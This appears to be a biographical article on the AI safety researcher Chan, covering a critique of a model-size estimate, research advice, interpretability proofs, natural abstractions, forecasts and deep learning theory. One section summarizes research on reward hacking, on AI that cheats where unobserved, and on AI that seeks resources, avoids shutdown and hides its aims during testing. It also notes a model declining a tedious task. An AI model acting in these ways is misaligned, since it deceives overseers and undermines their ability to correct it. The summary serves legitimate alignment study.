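Chan and Sturgeon found two main faults. One was that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. A model should have had a negative score for any tier in which it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Raising these scores helped small models most, because they tend to guess wrongly where larger ones decline to answer. With the small models' scores too high, scores seemed to rise only slowly with size, so a very high score seemed to require a gigantic model.

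The other fault was in the questions, of which Chan and Sturgeon flagged 131, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these asked about a researcher who shared a name with someone else.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Chan and Sturgeon took the drop as evidence that the method was unreliable, and did not think 1.5 trillion was likely to be the true size. The method's results for models of known size support that conclusion. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but Li's version estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected version estimated 0.68 trillion.

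One reader objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary, and that raising negative scores to zero made the line fit the known models better. The fit did improve, but the largest of those models had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the better fit only weakly supports an estimate six times as large.

Another of Li's findings held up in every test Chan and Sturgeon ran. Among models of the same size released between 2023 and April 2026, the newer ones were no better at recalling obscure facts.

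Li accepted the criticisms and explained that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code, data and website in about four days, with no review before release. Li then tried 12 combinations of settings, which produced estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that "no single point estimate is honest".

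## Mentoring, essays and changes of view

Chan has been a mentor at MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced ones for a full-time project of 10 to 12 weeks. MATS lists Chan's main research interests as mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. It doesn't give the years or projects of Chan's mentoring. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, lists 23 mentors for that winter. Chan isn't among them, so Chan probably mentored in a different round.

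### Advice to junior researchers

Chan's most common advice to junior researchers is in three short posts published in April 2026, during a writing residency called Inkhaven. Each post includes a warning about taking the advice too far.

The most common advice is to do quick sanity checks. For example, a language model may know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but score zero with ten disks because it won't write out the solution, which takes at least 1,023 moves. In one response, Claude Opus 4 showed that it knew the algorithm but refused to list every move, calling the task "extremely tedious and error prone". Reading the response would show a researcher the reason for the zero. Similarly, checking whether any scores fell below zero would have exposed the first fault in Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size. Chan thinks a researcher has gone too far if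 a check meant to take five minutes has grown over three hours into a huge system for having an AI classify every variable they can think of.

Chan's second piece of advice is to say precisely what you mean. Chan often reads a draft with many paragraphs and five or ten figures, can't find the point, and asks the writer what it is. About half the time the writer already knows and gives a clear, short answer that appears nowhere in the draft. If the main claim of a post is that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, Chan suggests using that as the title. The risk is cutting so much that only an assertion is left. Chan's example is a chart that the investor Masayoshi Son used to defend putting money into WeWork. The chart showed hypothetical future earnings, with no real data and no scale on the vertical axis.

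The last is to ask "why" one more time. For example, someone might say that people became attached to the model GPT-4o because it flattered them. The next question is why people haven't become as attached to other models that flatter them. In Chan's experience, good researchers can nearly always answer the first "why", but the second often reveals a gap in their understanding. However, people who never stop asking never publish anything, and a new collaborator may take the questions as distrust. Chan suggests asking "why" about twice for a blog post and three times for the central ideas of a paper.

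### How understanding a network shortens a proof

Chan credits Thomas Kwa, the METR colleague who led the time horizon paper, with this phrasing of the third piece of advice. The two had worked together on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists the paper among that program's results, with Kwa as the fellow. Jason Gross led the project and devised the proofs. Chan, the last of eight authors, led the writing and turned informal claims into formal theorems. This was typical of Chan's role at the time. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, Chan wrote that most of the value of the previous two years' work had come from technical writing and helping to finish projects.

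The paper is about proving that a network is accurate. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, so the method is infeasible for a realistic network.

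A shorter proof has to rule out errors on inputs that nobody has run, which is easier with knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the network pays more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of one, so a number that is four higher than another gets about 140 times as much.

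Their first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. To show that the network gets an input right, they only need to check simpler inputs containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one of the others. The proof then covers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can reuse most of the arithmetic from one combination to the next. A still shorter proof groups together the numbers far below the largest, which get very little attention, and assumes that any attention they get goes to whichever of them would do the most damage.

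The results for three of the proofs, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Small numbers treated as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The last column shows a measure that Chan devised. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behavior completely if the explanation behind the proof is right. With no explanation, that would take 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Shorter proofs generally left fewer of these numbers unexplained.

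The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must assume the worst about everything it skips. Causal scrubbing is a much less strict test because it chooses its replacements at random. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation guaranteed higher accuracy, so the guarantee can be used to grade the explanation. This grade is easier to interpret than a causal scrubbing percentage.

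The need to assume the worst is also the method's main weakness. A network contains many small irregularities that nobody can explain and that mostly cancel out. A proof can't assume that they cancel out unless it shows why. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. This happened in a network with a single layer, so the problem will probably be much worse in a large language model. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for arguments about what typically happens.

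Other researchers have adopted the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a test of accuracy and simplicity and cites later work by Wu et al. and Jaburi et al.

### Critiques of other people's ideas

Chan also wrote *Natural Abstractions* (2023) with Erik Jenner and Leon Lang. The post examines an idea of the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Jenner wrote most of it, while Chan wrote most of the survey of related work and a formal proof of one theorem.

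An abstraction is a summary that leaves out detail. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of every hair, because the hairs have no predictable effect on the mouse. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different minds, including AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same abstractions for reasons like this. If so, an AI would probably have concepts that people could recognize, which would make alignment easier. Wentworth also proposed describing natural abstractions mathematically as information that many parts of a system share.

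Chan proved Wentworth's "Telephone theorem", that each piece of information passing through a long chain of steps is, in the limit, either perfectly preserved or completely lost.

The main objection was that Wentworth's theorems did not support the most important claims. None of them showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions. Jenner and colleagues gave several reasons why the gap would be hard to close:

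- The theorems measure how much information a mind has, but ignore how it stores it. Two minds could hold exactly the same information in forms that neither could feasibly translate, as with a message and its encrypted version.
- They describe what survives over an infinite distance, while useful abstractions are more local. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing next to it, but no trace of it reaches another galaxy.
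- The answer can depend on how someone describes the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. If a physicist instead records their center of mass and the distance between them, the shared information disappears.

They also criticized the lack of major experiments two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a short summary captures whatever matters far away. The three critics disagreed because the theorems didn't address how short the summary would be.

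Wentworth accepted much of this, including that the last claim had been too strong, and was already working on storage and finite distances. But Wentworth thought the choice of description was a smaller problem, because the physical world is made of local pieces and there is little reason to mix variables from places far apart. One critic answered that the center of mass mixes such variables, and physicists use it all the time. Wentworth also defended the work's informal style, arguing that it is a mistake to write rigorous proofs before finding the right definitions, and that experiments are of little use when it isn't clear what they measure. The critics' case seems stronger on what the theorems had established, but it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Wentworth later conceded that finite distances had been harder to handle than expected.

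In a later review of the post, one of its authors stood by the criticisms but was unsure the post had been very useful, mainly because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then. Wentworth has continued the work with David Lorell, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists their paper on concepts that remain stable across different ways of describing the world.

Chan had earlier helped make a broader argument about why alignment might be hard. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann tried to connect older, rather abstract worries about AI with how developers train it. They assumed that developers would build a highly capable AI by training it on large amounts of data and then rewarding behavior that people rate highly.

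This rewards whatever looks good to people. In one experiment by other researchers, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. An AI that understood how people were training it could cheat only where they wouldn't notice, and punishing the cheating they did catch might teach it to cheat more subtly. An AI might also learn the wrong goal. Agents trained to collect keys and open boxes in a game where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when they already had more than they could use. Ngo and colleagues also argued that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to gain resources, avoid being shut down, and hide these aims during testing.

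Their evidence for the first two steps came from real systems, though mostly simple ones. The third step was much more speculative, and they acknowledged that they had to be cautious about behavior nobody had clearly observed. They still thought it was worth analyzing in advance, because the first clear evidence might come too late.

### Forecasts and risk

In March 2024 Chan compared current beliefs with those of fall 2018. Chan's median date for human-level AI would have been around 2050 to 2060 in 2018, but by 2024 Chan thought it would probably arrive by 2035.

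The main reason was that AI had needed fewer new ideas than Chan expected. In 2018 Chan's picture of advanced AI came largely from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that explicitly search through possible moves. Chan thought human-level AI would need many more "key insights" about intelligence. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 raised some doubts, because it used fairly ordinary methods on a large scale. But Chan came to believe only with GPT-2, in 2019, that simply training larger models on more data would keep making them more capable.

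The same change helps explain why Chan stopped expecting a sudden takeoff. If progress depends on a few missing insights, finding the last one could transform AI very quickly. In 2018 Chan would have put the chance of a slower takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years, at less than 30%. By 2024 Chan expected AI to become very valuable well before it was transformative.

Chan also thought catastrophe was substantially less likely than before, especially one in which an AI directly kills everyone, but gave no probability. One reason was the growth in the number of full-time AI safety researchers, which Chan put at about 20 in 2018 and between 300 and 1,000 in 2024. Chan was also more hopeful that governments could slow AI down, and that improvised safety methods with little theory behind them would keep working on more powerful systems. But slower progress would also give people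 more time to misuse powerful AI, which Chan had become more worried about.

In 2018 Chan believed that solving the technical alignment problem was necessary and sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe. By 2024 Chan thought governance was also necessary, and doubted that people working without AI's help would solve alignment well enough to hand control to a powerful AI.

One reader remarked that these changes closely tracked those of the average person in the San Francisco Bay Area who worries about AI risk. Chan and many of those people were reacting to the same events and to each other, so his changes of view are weak independent evidence about AI. They are also more than two years old, and his forecast may have changed since.

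Chan left beliefs about the leading AI companies out of the public list, not wanting to risk annoying METR without checking with its communications staff. In early 2026 Chan criticized OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War, which allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". A policy expert warned in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that those purposes could include analyzing Americans' data bought from brokers. OpenAI maintained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it could enforce its limits because the models run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems and with its staff involved.

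### Second thoughts about deep learning theory

In the 2024 list, Chan also called academic theory about machine learning "basically" useless for alignment so far. Chan returned to the subject in April 2026 with a skeptical review of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and colleagues, followed by *The paper that killed deep learning theory*.

The essay is about why neural networks do well on examples they haven't seen. The traditional answer in learning theory is a "generalization bound", a limit on how much worse a system can do on new examples than on its training examples. The bound is tight if the system can learn only fairly simple patterns and has plenty of data. But by the usual measures, networks are so flexible that they should just memorize their training data. When Chan entered the field in early 2016, theorists were cautiously optimistic that they would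 find another sense in which trained networks were simple.

Later that year, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on images with random labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as they did with the correct labels. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network matched 95.2% of the random training labels.

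Random labels have no pattern, so a network trained on them can only guess the labels of new CIFAR-10 images, and is right about 10% of the time. Its accuracy drops by about 90 percentage points between the training images and new ones. A bound on this drop that depends only on the kind of network and the training method must allow for a drop that large. Both are the same when the labels are correct, so the bound must allow the same drop there too, and it explains almost nothing about why real networks work. Common techniques for discouraging memorization don't explain it either, because networks did well on new images without them and could still memorize a great deal with them.

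Chan admitted that "killed" was an exaggeration. The result does not rule out bounds that vary with the function a network learns, and one reader pointed out that a standard 2014 textbook already covered such bounds. Chan regards a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and colleagues as further evidence against the older approaches.

Dmitry Vaintrob objected that Chan was treating several kinds of theory as one. He argued that physicists before the Second World War had only partial theories of the sun, but that these were steps toward a complete one. Chan replied that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from, while deep learning theory had nothing comparable. Chan still wanted much more research on theory, but thought that any new approach should start with a clear new insight or produce interesting experimental results.

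Within days, after talking with Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni and reading more papers, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had reconsidered theories that assume infinitely many neurons in each layer, which makes the mathematics easier. Chan had mostly been thinking of one version, the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the combined output of a network's N neurons by 1/√N. Each weight then moves by only about 1/√N during training, so the network hardly changes what its neurons detect and only learns how to combine them, whereas real networks learn new features.

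Mean-field theory multiplies the output by 1/N instead. Training can then move the weights by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network grows, so the network does learn features. For several years this worked only for two-layer networks. Greg Yang's "Tensor Programs" extended it to deeper ones and led to μP, a practical method that lets engineers find good training settings on a narrow network and reuse them on a much wider one.

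Chan already knew about μP, but had credited it to Yang's individual brilliance. Chan admitted having missed earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through a network. That work was also called mean-field theory, and Chan had apparently confused the two. Because Yang had built on it, Chan now saw a research tradition that had made progress over many years and produced predictions that held up in practice.

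The retraction was partial. Chan still thought theorists were far from explaining why networks generalize or which features they learn, and considered the random-label result damning for the older bounds. In reply to a reader, Chan agreed that μP by itself had little to do with safety, so the 2024 verdict on theory's value for alignment mostly stands. But Chan planned to start recommending mean-field theory and Tensor Programs to young people who like mathematics more than engineering, who often ask Chan what to study.
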